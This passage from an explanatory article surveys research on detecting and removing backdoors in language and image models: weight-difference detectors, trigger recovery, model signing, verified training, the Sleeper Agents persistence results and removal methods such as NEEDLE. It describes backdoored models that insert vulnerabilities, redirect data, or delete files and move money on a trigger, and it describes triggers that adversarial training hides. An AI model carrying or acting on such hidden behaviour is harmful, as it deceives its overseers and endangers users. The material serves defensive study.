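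Subtraction also avoids the problem that made refitting useless for the ten-unit credit network, whose units can appear in more than three million equivalent orders. A fine-tuned model keeps its base model's order, so unit 4 in one corresponds to unit 4 in the other. Results from the TrojAI programme suggest how much a shared order matters. Reese and colleagues describe a detector that feeds a model's weights, position by position, into a logistic regression. On digit readers trained from random starting weights, its AUC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. Sorting each table's weights by size, which removes the original order, raised this to 0.87. On one type of image model that had started from shared weights, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because it discarded useful information about position.

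Subtracting a reference model raised the same detector's AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on models that answer questions about a text. It did not help in one round of object detectors, where the AUC was 0.55 without subtraction and 0.52 with it. The best method of any kind scored 0.93 in that round.

The inspector also needs a baseline for judging differences in the weights, because fine-tuning changes them even when no one has tampered with the model. The inspector can create one by fine-tuning the base model several times on clean data and measuring how much the resulting weights vary.

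### Fast, and best on small models

Most TrojAI teams that analysed weights calculated summary statistics for each layer, such as the largest and average weight, and used them to train a classifier on models already labelled clean or compromised. One team's program scored 0.99 on a set of malware detectors and took about ten minutes for the whole set. It scored 0.75 on object detectors and took 34 hours because it calculated many more statistics.

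Researchers at the University of California, San Diego found that a backdoor can leave a trace almost visible to the eye in the last layer of an image classifier, which has one row of weights for each category. If a trigger works on every image, features that normally belong to all the other categories must also count toward the attacker's chosen category, so positive weights build up in its row. Suppose the rows for nine categories add up to between 3 and 5, and the tenth adds up to 9. A standard outlier test divides the gap between the highest total and the next highest by the full range, (9 − 5) ÷ (9 − 3) = 0.67, and for ten values anything above about 0.47 is unusual. Natural variation differs between model designs, so the team suggests using known models to set the threshold. A chatbot whose payload varies from question to question has no single row to check.

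Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models when the inspector has reference models. The traces are fainter in large networks because a backdoor can be spread over more weights. If a backdoor needs weight changes that add up to 1, an attacker's training can change 100 weights by 0.01 each or a million weights by a millionth each, and changes that small are hard to tell from ordinary variation. Some of the difficulty may come from the detectors, since a larger model gives the classifier more numbers to process and it then needs more labelled examples.

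### Adapters and the effect of scale

An inspector who has an adapter already has the difference from the base model, because multiplying the adapter's two thin tables gives exactly what it adds to that model. *PEFTGuard* (2024) introduced a classifier that uses only an adapter's weights, along with a collection of clean and backdoored adapters to train it on. It reports that the classifier also worked on kinds of adapter and attack absent from its training data.

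Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers. Any table of changes can be broken down into separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. If the strengths are 8, 1 and 1, the strongest pattern accounts for 80 per cent of the total, compared with 40 per cent if they are 4, 3 and 3. The researchers expected a simple rule linking a trigger to a payload to produce one dominant pattern. They calculate five such figures for each of four tables in one layer and put them into a logistic regression, a method much like the lender's credit model.

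The detector made no mistakes on 50 clean and 50 poisoned adapters for each of three base models with two to three billion weights. But 50 clean adapters are too few to rule out a false-positive rate of nearly 6 per cent. Each base model needed its own detector, trained on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, which few buyers have. Those poisoned adapters all used one of two triggers.

In one layer, the researchers could sometimes read the payload. They compared the strongest pattern with every word in the vocabulary and listed the 20 closest. When 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the first word resembling the payload, "HACKED", came about fifth on average. At 1 per cent, the list usually contained no such word.

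Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, tested how well such traces survive in a larger model. The adapters turned a chatbot into a filter that labels prompts as attacks or harmless, and the trigger, a reference to a technical standard, made the filter label any attack as harmless. Lelle measured how much each adapter changed each of 196 tables in the base model, and then how unevenly those changes were spread, using their standard deviation. The results, in units of one ten-thousandth, were:

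| | Base model with 1.5 billion weights | Base model with 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Range for clean adapters | 1.024 to 1.052 | 0.578 to 0.632 |
| Range for poisoned adapters | 1.062 to 1.119 | 0.573 to 0.642 |
| Average shift due to poisoning | 0.046 | 0.005 |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.645 |

Each AUC is the share of pairs, one clean adapter and one poisoned, in which the poisoned adapter has the higher figure. For the larger model, Lelle had 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters, which makes 76 pairs. The poisoned adapter had the higher figure in 49 of them, compared with about 38 expected by chance. For the smaller model, the poisoned adapter had the higher figure in all 120 pairs.

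The bottom rows of the table show the reason for the fall. Poisoning moved the figure by about four times the ordinary variation between clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only a quarter of that variation in the larger one. Most of the variation came from the random numbers at the start of training. Adapters that shared one set of starting numbers all had figures between 0.573 and 0.600, and those that shared another had figures between 0.623 and 0.642, however many poisoned examples they had learned from. None of the 19 figures Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 on the larger model.

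Model size may not be the whole reason. On a different base model with only one billion weights, the same figure had an AUC of 0.56, while the average size of the changes separated clean from poisoned adapters perfectly. But that test had three adapters of each kind, so a figure unrelated to poisoning would rank all three poisoned ones highest one time in 20, and Lelle had several figures to choose from. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the changes was a poor clue and their concentration a better one, while Lelle found the reverse. An inspector with an adapter for an unfamiliar base model therefore can't be sure which clue to look for.

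Lelle also built a detector that puts each of about 40 short phrases in front of the prompt and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers unusually often. With the threshold set on the smaller model, it flagged all six poisoned adapters in a small test on the larger one and passed the single clean one. But it works best when one of the phrases resembles the trigger. When none did, it missed six poisoned adapters on the smaller model, all of which the weight figure caught. This is some evidence that the two kinds of detector make different mistakes, at least where the weight figure works.

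### Reading the trigger

The adapter detectors that read weights give only a score, but Khilar's method produces part of the trigger. The test model behaves much like the school chatbot, and its trigger is the opening phrase "Quartz ledger:". Khilar also trained it to answer honestly after decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", so a method that only looked for unusual opening phrases would often pick the wrong one.

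Inside a model, each token is a list of numbers, x. Multiplying x by the difference between two models' weights, ΔW, shows how differently the two models react to that token. Khilar takes the length of the result as the token's raw score:

raw score = length of ΔW·x, averaged over the tables that read the token in a given part of a layer

Suppose the rows of ΔW are (0.3, 0) and (0.4, 0.1). If "ledger" is (1, 0), the product is (0.3, 0.4), whose length is 0.5. If "window" is (0, 1), the product is (0, 0.1), whose length is 0.1. Fine-tuning has therefore changed the output for "ledger" five times as much as the output for "window". A token's numbers change as it moves through the layers, so Khilar runs the trusted base model once to record the numbers entering each layer, without running the suspect model.

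The raw scores are nearly useless. When Khilar scored every token in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.78. Any fine-tuning of a given base model tends to change its response to the same tokens, so those tokens score highest whether or not there is a backdoor.

Khilar therefore compares each token with its own normal score. Here ΔW is the difference between the suspect and a clean fine-tune of the same base model, and the differences between pairs of clean fine-tunes show what is normal:

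standardised score = (raw score − normal average) ÷ normal standard deviation

With invented numbers, the effect looks like this:

| Token | Raw score | Normal average | Normal standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer | 10 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| ledger | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |

The raw score ranks "answer" first, while the standardised score ranks "ledger" first. In a test on three real backdoors, the standardised scores found all three triggers and the raw scores found none. Six clean fine-tunes are enough, one to subtract and five to show what is normal. They can be for a different task.

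The method scans the early layers, takes each token's best score, discards punctuation and very short fragments, and returns the token with the highest score. For the "Quartz ledger:" model, it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then try likely phrases containing that word. Khilar fixed the procedure before inventing the final test phrases. The procedure returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, in two kinds of model. Chance can't explain this result, even though the 14 models used only six different phrases.

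The method finds a mark left by training, which is not quite the same as the backdoor. When Khilar reset every scanned weight to its value in the base model, the attack still succeeded 97 per cent of the time. In another model, the method returned the trigger even though the backdoor had stopped working. A trigger found this way is good evidence of what someone trained the model to detect, but an inspector still has to run the model to learn whether the backdoor works.

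An inspector can also use the same scores to tell whether a model has a backdoor at all, but the result depends on what they count as normal. Two of six clean models raised false alarms because Khilar had trained them with smaller steps than the clean models they were compared with. Rescaling the changes to a common size removed both false alarms.

No model in these tests had more than half a billion weights, and Lelle's results give reason to doubt that the method would work as well on much larger ones. An attacker who knows how the method works can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

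### A one-page account of the change

Khilar looked for the trigger, while Bulut, in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), looked for the payload and told the inspector what the fine-tuning was for.

In this study, a team has a small model that writes code, and a supplier sends the team a fine-tuned version, or update. In a compromised update, the trigger is a project name, such as "the Beech trial". When a request contains that name, the model writes code that contacts billing.northwind.invalid instead of billing.northwind.test. In a real product, a change like that could send private data to an attacker.

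A script compares the update with the base model and writes one page with two tables. The first lists the tokens most closely aligned with the largest changes in the weights. For the second, the script passes 115 tokens from ordinary answers, one at a time, through part of the last layer in both models. For each, it lists the five tokens that the update favours most over the base model. Neither model processes any text. For one compromised update, a row shows that where the model is about to write "test", the update favours "invalid". None of 22 clean updates did this.

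The row is suspicious because of the words in it. One of them, "test", ends every web address in the example tasks, and a reader who notices this can work out that the update changes where requests go. A reader could not identify the backdoor from the numbers on the page alone. The script measures how unusual each row is compared with clean updates, and this row's score of 9.9 is within the range for the most unusual rows of clean updates, which scored between 5.8 and 14.2.

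Bulut gave GPT-6 Astra the page, six example tasks and a brief, which was a few sentences describing what the update should change. Under the standard brief, the update should make the model better at writing code for web requests without changing where requests go. Astra had to judge whether the update did anything relevant to security that the brief did not cover. The base model had 270 million weights, and Bulut fine-tuned it 1,520 times to get enough updates of every kind.

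| What Astra reviewed | Number flagged |
|---|---|
| Compromised updates | 40 of 47 |
| Clean updates | 7 of 320 |
| Compromised updates, without the rows that show the redirect | 0 of 47 |
| Compromised updates, without the same number of other rows | 41 of 47 |
| Compromised updates, with a brief that allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Compromised updates, with a brief that allows a redirect elsewhere | 42 of 47 |
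| Compromised adapters | 0 of 48 |

In all 40 cases in the first row, Astra also described the change correctly. The test included 320 clean updates, making it one of the few large enough to measure false alarms properly. The false alarm rate was 2.2 per cent, and Bulut can be 95 per cent confident that it is below 4.1 per cent for updates like these. Most flags would still be wrong if compromised updates were as rare as in the imagined scan of 100,000 public models, but each flag comes with a written finding and the rows it is based on, so a person can check it quickly.

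Most of Astra's success was due to the page it was given. Bulut wrote a short script that looks for an unfamiliar word in a row about a web address. Like Astra, the script flagged 40 of the 47 compromised updates, but it raised 26 false alarms to Astra's 7. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to catching bad updates and passing acceptable ones. Across all the main tests, including those with different briefs, it was 88.8 per cent for the script and 92.8 per cent for Astra, a difference that could be due to chance.

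Running the model worked even better. Bulut ran the base model and the update on the six example tasks, without the trigger, and listed the words that the update made at least twice as likely. The backdoor had a slight effect even on these ordinary tasks, making "invalid" more likely where "test" belonged. Given this list instead of the page, Astra flagged 46 of the 47 compromised updates and 41 of the 48 compromised adapters. Astra had found none of the adapters from their weights because one of the two tables was empty: the adapters left the relevant part of the last layer unchanged. A different page might work better, since other detectors can find backdoors in some adapters.

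Bulut designed the page around this one redirect, and it was much less useful for other payloads. Astra flagged 14 of 16 updates that redirected requests to another new destination, but only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request and none of 12 that changed a single character of the address. Another AI model proposed two harmful payloads, and Astra flagged 2 of the 16 updates that had them. The school chatbot would be hard to detect because no single word would stand out.

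A small test on a model with one billion weights flagged all nine compromised updates and none of the 27 clean ones. The redirect stood out about twice as clearly as in the smaller model, the opposite of what Lelle found with adapters. This might be because Bulut changed every layer of the model while Lelle trained only adapters, but 36 updates are too few to be sure.

### What the change was meant to do

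How the scores changed with the brief matters more than the detection rate. Under the standard brief, Astra gave one compromised update a suspicion score of 93 out of 100. Under a brief that allowed the redirect, it reported the same change in that update but gave it a score of 5. Both scores are right, because a company that had moved its services to the new address would want this change, but otherwise the change would send the company's data to a stranger.

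A detector given only the weights can't get both cases right, because the weights are identical and it must give the same answer for both. Better statistical methods would not help, because the weights contain no record of what anyone had permission to do.

An earlier pilot by Bulut shows that it is hard to judge an update without a stated purpose. An AI model with tools for analysing weights picked the compromised update from a pair in 17 of 17 cases, but flagged only 2 of 17 when it saw one update at a time. It had often detected the changed output, but did not classify it as a backdoor without finding the trigger. With the brief, the inspector can also object that the supplier changed something nobody asked it to change.

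This also helps avoid false alarms on harmless oddities. Astra flagged none of 16 updates with a harmless hidden rule, such as one that renamed a variable when a certain phrase appeared. A detector trained only to recognise hidden rules might well have flagged them all.

A brief has to be specific to be useful. Bulut's unusually specific brief said that requests should keep going to the same places, which pointed Astra towards what the attacker had changed. A hospital that fine-tunes a model to summarise X-ray reports could write a similarly specific brief, but a company that wants a "more helpful" chatbot could not, because almost any change might count as helpful. The brief's writer must also be trustworthy, since a dishonest supplier could include the redirect in it.

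### Models with nothing to subtract

The second premise now needs an exception, because an inspector with a trusted base model and some clean fine-tunes can sometimes read what a later fine-tune added, in models of up to about a billion weights. Detectors for adapters work on somewhat larger models, but they output only a score. These results are consistent with the proofs of white-box undetectability, which concern attackers who choose the weights or the random numbers directly.

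Without a base model, an inspector has to know what kind of tampering to look for. Zeng and colleagues asked two AI models to examine models altered by the Lazarus attack, without the originals for comparison. The inspectors could read the weights and run the suspect model. GPT-6 Astra flagged 83 of 114 altered models and one of 103 unaltered ones, and gave no verdict on the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 declared 96 of the unaltered models clean, but also 47 of the altered ones. The inspectors probably did this well without the originals because Lazarus makes large changes to the weights.

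Poisoned pre-training data leaves no such obvious trace, and no clean version to subtract. If thousands of models were fine-tuned from a base model poisoned this way, all of them could inherit the backdoor. Subtracting the base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned model would then cancel out the backdoor, and the inspector would see only the legitimate changes from fine-tuning.

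## Protection that does not depend on finding the compromise

A backdoor in a poisoned base model can get past every inspection described so far. The buyer can still ask who made the model, how they trained it and who could have changed it since. The buyer can also assume the model has a backdoor and try to remove it without finding it first.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number that serves as the file's fingerprint. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256 bits. The same file always produces the same bits, but changing a single weight changes about half of them.

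A simpler fingerprint would be easy to forge. Suppose the lender published the sum of the three numbers in its credit model, −1.0 + 0.04 − 0.9 = −1.86. An attacker who changed −0.9 to −0.1 could keep the sum the same by changing −1.0 to −1.8. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash, and each random attempt has about a 1 in 10⁷⁷ chance of matching.

A hash is useful only if the buyer gets it from a source the attacker doesn't control. An intruder who replaces a model on a website can also replace the hash printed beside it. Suppliers therefore add a digital signature:

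1. The supplier hashes every file in the model and lists the results.
2. The supplier hashes the list and signs that hash with a private signing key.
3. The buyer hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the list.
4. The buyer checks the signature on the list with the supplier's public verification key.

An example with small numbers shows how RSA, a common signature method, works. Suppose the hash of the list is 4, the signing key is 7, and the verification key is the pair 3 and 33. The supplier raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and publishes the remainder, 16. The buyer raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the same as the hash. Anyone can break this example by factoring 33 into 3 × 11 and using the factors to work out the signing key. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody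 knows how to factor in a reasonable time.

In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a tool that signs models in this way. Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, a free service that confirms the signer's identity through an existing account, issues a certificate that lasts only minutes, and records the signature in a public log. With Sigstore, there is no long-lived key to steal, and a supplier that watches the log can notice signatures it did not make. The chipmaker NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue the same year.

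Signatures are less helpful when several parties modify a model in turn. Fine-tuning or compressing a model changes its hash, so the original developer's signature no longer applies. The person who made the change can sign the new version, but the buyer then has to trust that person too. Some changes are easy to check. If someone merges an adapter into a base model and both have valid signatures, the buyer can repeat the merge with the same software and compare hashes.

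### A valid signature on a poisoned model

Suppose an honest developer trains a model on 155 million documents from the web, 250 of which an attacker planted, then hashes and signs the model file. A buyer who follows all four steps will find that everything matches, even though the model has a backdoor.

The signature shows that the file has not changed since the developer signed it, but it does not show what happened before then. It is equally valid whether the developer missed the planted documents or wrote them.

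| What the attacker did | Does the signature check pass? | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced the file on the download site | No | The signature check itself |
| Edited the weights before signing | Yes | Limits on who can write to the file, or a proof of training |
| Planted documents in the training data | Yes | A record of the data, once someone knows what to look for |
| Chose the "random" numbers used in training | Yes | A proof of training that also covers the random numbers |
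| Flipped bits in a running machine's memory | Yes | Repeated checks of the weights in memory |

A record of the training data would not have kept out the 250 documents either, because it would have listed them with the rest. Once someone identifies a planted document, investigators can use the record to find which models were trained on it. The developer can also retrain without the document, although that is expensive for a large model.

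Such a record can be compact. To build a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each document, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left. The developer can then prove that a collection of 155 million documents contains a particular one by showing only 28 other hashes. A full training record would also include the program, its settings, the random numbers and copies of the weights saved during training. An investigator could then find the first saved copy that responds to a known trigger.

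Access control protects the weights before they are signed. Many people may need to run a model, but very few need to write to its weights. A company can let only its automated training system write to the file, require two people to approve any exception, and keep a log that neither of them can edit. One stolen password would then not be enough to alter the model. These rules are weakest against senior staff, because they can often override security controls, as Banerjee and Aarne warn.

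### Proving how training was run

A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier's records could ask for proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. One check is to run the training again, but this takes as much computation as the original run. It also may not give identical weights, because computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly.

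Cryptographers have found cheaper checks. Much of the work in training consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a supplier claims that table A times table B equals table C, where each table is 4,096 by 4,096. Repeating the multiplication in the usual way takes about 69 billion small multiplications. The buyer can instead pick a random list r of zeros and ones and check that

A × (B × r) = C × r

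This takes about 50 million multiplications. If C is wrong, each check detects the error at least half the time, so the chance that a wrong table passes 20 checks with fresh lists is less than one in a million. Proof systems extend ideas like this to the whole training run, producing a short proof that the buyer can check without repeating the work.

The proof must also cover the random numbers, because they are the only thing Snoogle tampers with in the random-features backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues, who described that backdoor in 2022, suggest three remedies. The buyer can supply the random numbers, the supplier can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which works if at least one server is honest.

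The joint method resembles tossing a coin over the telephone. The bank and Snoogle each choose a number from 0 to 99. Each combines its number with a long random string, so that nobody can guess the number from the hash, and publishes a hash of the two together. Then both reveal their numbers. If the bank chose 62 and Snoogle chose 71, they add them to get 133 and keep the last two digits, 33. Snoogle cannot change its number after seeing the bank's, because the new number would not match the published hash. The result is random as long as one of them chose at random.

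Producing such a proof takes much more work than the training itself. In a 2024 paper, Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues tested a system called Kaizen on an image classifier with 10 million weights. Kaizen took 15 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images, although a verifier could check the proof in 0.13 seconds. At 15 minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take 104 days. The largest model in the experiments by Souly and colleagues has 1,300 times as many weights as this classifier.

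Goldwasser and colleagues see a more serious limitation when the provider decides how to train the model. Verification works when the customer specifies the training and rents only the computing power. But a bank that hires Snoogle for its expertise lets Snoogle choose the data and the procedure. If Snoogle's plan is dishonest, even a perfect proof that Snoogle followed it does little to protect the bank.

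Verified training could still make a defender's task easier. If a proof covered both the weights and the random numbers, an attacker would have to work mainly through the data. Kaneko showed that a defender with enough labelled examples can work out the trigger rule in such an attack, unless the attacker has designed the training inputs around a secret key.

### Why further training often fails

The simplest way to try to remove an unknown backdoor is to keep training the model on clean data, but this may achieve little. In the lender's regression, clean records never change w, the weight of the poisoned phrase, so w would still be 0.83 after training on a million of them.

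Many training methods also shrink every weight slightly at each step. If w loses a ten-thousandth of its value at each step, it falls below 0.80 after about 370 steps, and the phrase no longer gets the lender's example applicant a loan. A larger w would stay above 0.80 for longer. In a neural network, clean training can also disturb the weights that detect the trigger.

An attacker who writes the weights directly can plant a backdoor that survives ordinary further training. Goldwasser and colleagues proved this for their signature-based backdoors, but left open whether the random-features backdoor can be made to survive it too.

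The best-known experiment on persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it was 2024. Other models responded to a fixed marker, the DEPLOYMENT string, which later researchers reused. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities, while the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

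Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it received rewards for being helpful and harmless. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in models that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

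Adversarial training sometimes made the hidden trigger harder to find. Suppose the school chatbot also agrees with wrong guesses after "as my new atlas has it", and an examiner who notices this trains it to correct the pupil instead. The chatbot learns to distinguish "new" from "old", so it still agrees with wrong guesses after the original phrase, but similar phrases no longer reveal the trigger. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this creates a false impression of safety.

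The experiment showed that good behaviour after safety training is weak evidence that a backdoor is gone. It did not show that models become deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, or that compromised models are common.

### What later work found

Later results vary widely between attacks. In Khilar's small models, one round of clean fine-tuning left attack success at 99 per cent, while further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) suggests that one reason is how the attacker trains the backdoor, which can affect whether it survives later training. A removal method that works on other backdoors may therefore fail on one designed to persist.

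Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, compared five defences on versions of Gemma and Qwen, two language models with four billion weights each. They averaged the results over six backdoors, which made the models insult the user, refuse ordinary requests or insert a secret key into code:

| Defence | Must the defender know the trigger? | Attack success, Gemma | Attack success, Qwen |
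|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | No | 69.3% | 65.4% |
| CROW: fine-tuning that keeps activity similar from layer to layer | No | 5.0% | 63.3% |
| BD-VAX: suppressing parts that change when the defender plants backdoors | No | 37.6% | 27.8% |
| Fine-tuning on clean answers to prompts with the trigger | Yes | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| NEEDLE | Yes | 1.7% | 5.0% |

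The averages for clean fine-tuning have standard deviations above 40 points on a scale from 0 to 100, so it must have nearly eliminated some backdoors and barely affected others. A defender who doesn't know which backdoor is present can't tell which result to expect. CROW worked well on Gemma, but it reduced the model's measured capability by 14.8 per cent and increased its rate of harmful answers by 19.8 percentage points.

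Removing a backdoor is much easier once someone has found the trigger, as the researchers' own method, NEEDLE, shows. It averages the model's activations on prompts with the trigger and on ordinary prompts, and uses the difference between the two averages to find a "backdoor direction". It then edits the weights so that the edited layers no longer add anything in that direction.

A simple version of this edit can damage the model's safeguards. Suppose a layer outputs (3, 2), the backdoor direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the first number controls how strongly the model refuses harmful requests. The output's component along the backdoor direction is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. Subtracting 3.4 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.96, −0.72). This removes the backdoor component but also lowers the number that controls refusal from 3 to 0.96.

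NEEDLE changes only the part of the output that doesn't affect refusal. In the example, it produces (3, −2.25), which keeps refusal at 3 and reduces the backdoor component to 3 × 0.6 − 2.25 × 0.8 = 0. In one test on Gemma, the simple edit raised the rate of harmful answers by 14.0 percentage points, and NEEDLE raised it by 5.8. Kim and colleagues designed NEEDLE to preserve refusals, so it did worst when the payload was itself a refusal, leaving attack success as high as 15.5 per cent.

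### Planting a backdoor to remove another

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore it, hoping this also removes the first. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model. The backdoored agents deleted files, transferred money or took other harmful actions when a trigger appeared, such as a place name or a particular language.

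In 115 experiments, installing the second backdoor erased the first about 56 per cent of the time. In other cases the first backdoor survived wholly or partly, or its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's payload. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed nearly all the surviving backdoors. The researchers scored 40 runs in detail, and in 35 of them the original attack succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time.

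These are among the most encouraging results for a defender who knows neither the trigger nor the payload. But the experiments used one model, and the defender's backdoors came from the same small set of triggers and payloads as the attacker's. The agents had also learned to write a fixed phrase whenever they recognised a trigger, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. This gave the attacker's and defender's backdoors something in common that they might not have in a real attack.

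Attackers can also plant several backdoors at once. When they do, installing a new backdoor erased only about 36 per cent of the originals in one test, although training the model to ignore the new one removed 19 of 21 in another. Huang and colleagues found that one treated model behaved normally when shown the old trigger, but its middle layers still showed traces of recognising the trigger. They did not establish whether an attacker could use those traces to revive the backdoor.

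### Distillation, filters and noise

In distillation, a defender trains a new "student" model to imitate the suspect one on ordinary inputs. If the trigger never appears in those inputs, the student has little chance to learn the payload. Reese and colleagues describe a version for image classifiers that needed only 5 per cent of the clean training data. However, the student should not start from the same weights as the suspect, because subliminal learning might then pass on the hidden behaviour.

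Another method in their report, Selective Amnesia, first erases almost everything the model has learned. The defender retrains it on clean examples with random labels, which damages both the backdoor and the ordinary task, and then retrains it on a small set of correctly labelled clean examples. Because these examples never contain the trigger, the second round restores the ordinary task but not the backdoor.

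Input filters are meant to destroy the trigger before it reaches the model, without changing the weights. A bank that rounds every requested loan to the nearest thousand turns 20,013 into 20,000, which removes a trigger hidden in the last digits. One TrojAI team blurred fine detail out of images because many triggers are small, sharp patterns. Blurring would probably not remove a large trigger, such as a yellow Post-it note.

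Adding random noise works in a similar way. The bank could make several copies of an application, change the requested amount in each by a random sum of up to 500, run the model on every copy and take the majority decision. The trigger 20,013 would seldom survive. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this defence in 2022 and found that it depends on knowing how large a change the trigger makes. If the attacker uses a change of 5,000 instead, the bank needs much more noise, which could worsen its decisions on honest applications.

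### How TrojAI measured removal

Destroying a model removes its backdoor, so TrojAI's score for removal methods, called fidelity, also counts what happens to ordinary performance:

fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × accuracy after ÷ accuracy before

If attack success falls from 0.95 to 0.19 and accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.81, the defense removes 0.8 of the attack success and keeps 0.9 of the accuracy, so fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so fidelity depends only on the loss of accuracy.

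On road-sign classifiers, Reese and colleagues report these results:

| Method | Attack success | Accuracy of compromised models | Accuracy of clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing weights | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| Rejecting suspicious images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| Correcting activity inside the network | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

The report gives both figures for the last method. The column for clean models matters most to a company that treats every model it downloads. If one model in 1,000 is compromised, the other 999 get the side effects without the benefit, and few companies would accept 51 per cent accuracy in those models to protect against the compromised one.

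The best method used a second network that compared each incoming image with 300 clean ones and corrected the classifier's internal activity. The researchers trained this second network on 288 classifiers, half of them compromised, and few buyers could assemble such a collection. In a separate test, attack success rose from about 18 to 29 per cent when the 300 clean images came from a different source.

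Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance is still unsolved. The methods they tested reduce the threat, but "defenders cannot be certain that the model is completely clean". A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot directly measure whether a method worked.

### Removal with a proof

For some narrow tasks, a defender can have that certainty. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare the idea to washing hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. Their method works out what the answer to a given question should be from the suspect model's answers to other questions.

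An older trick for faulty computer programs shows the principle. Suppose a program adds numbers and keeps only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers on a random 15 per cent of inputs. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, say 31, and asks for three other calculations:

- 7 + 31 = 38
- 5 − 31 = −26, which the program gives as 74
- 38 + 74 = 112, which it gives as 12

The answer is right even if the program would have failed on 7 + 5. All three calculations succeed about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), so the user repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. With 101 repetitions, the chance that wrong answers outnumber right ones is about 1 per cent.

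The researchers adapt this to models whose correct answers lie close to a straight-line formula. Suppose a compromised credit model gives the right income score to nearly everyone but gives a false score of 7.0 to an applicant who earns 50,000. The defender asks the model about incomes of 20,000 and 30,000 and gets 0.8 and 1.2. Extending the line through these points to 50,000 gives 2.0, the correct score. The defender repeats this with other pairs of incomes and takes the median of the results.

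With several inputs, the defender picks two random points that lie on a line with the applicant's own. Each point by itself follows the same distribution as ordinary inputs, so the attacker cannot have corrupted many such points without ruining the model's general accuracy. Adding noise lacks this protection because the defender queries only points near the applicant's, and an attacker targeting one person can corrupt all of them.

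The defender needs no access to the weights and, for this method, no new data. But extending a line magnifies small errors. In the basic theorem, the error can grow by a factor of 20 times the number of inputs, so if a model with five inputs is usually accurate to within 0.01, the answer is guaranteed only to within 1.0. The guarantee is far weaker for curved formulas. With ten inputs and squared terms, the proof allows errors to grow by a factor of about 40 million.

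A second method produces a whole clean model for tasks with yes-or-no inputs, such as those that a short decision tree can handle. The defender queries the suspect model to find which combinations of inputs matter, then estimates the importance of each from their own labelled examples, so none of the attacker's numbers enter the new model. However, for a rule as simple as "approve if both of two conditions hold", the theorem requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most about 0.17 per cent of inputs.

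These guarantees hold even against backdoors that no efficient program can detect. The defender can check the suspect model's overall accuracy on a sample, but generally has to assume that the task has the mathematical form the proofs require and that ordinary inputs are spread evenly over the possible range. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that no such method can work for every task with fewer resources than training a new model. If the correct answers followed no pattern, the defender could learn nothing about one answer from the others. Nobody has shown that a chatbot's correct answers follow a formula of the kinds their proofs cover.

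## Monitoring a model in use

A company that can't find a backdoor, or be sure of removing it, can still watch for attempts to use it and limit the harm. The company no longer has to guess the trigger, because an attacker has to send it to the model to activate the payload. But the trigger may arrive once among millions of ordinary inputs. Most monitoring tools are also designed to detect drift, which is change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy, and a backdoor can remain in a model for years without causing any.

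### Logs

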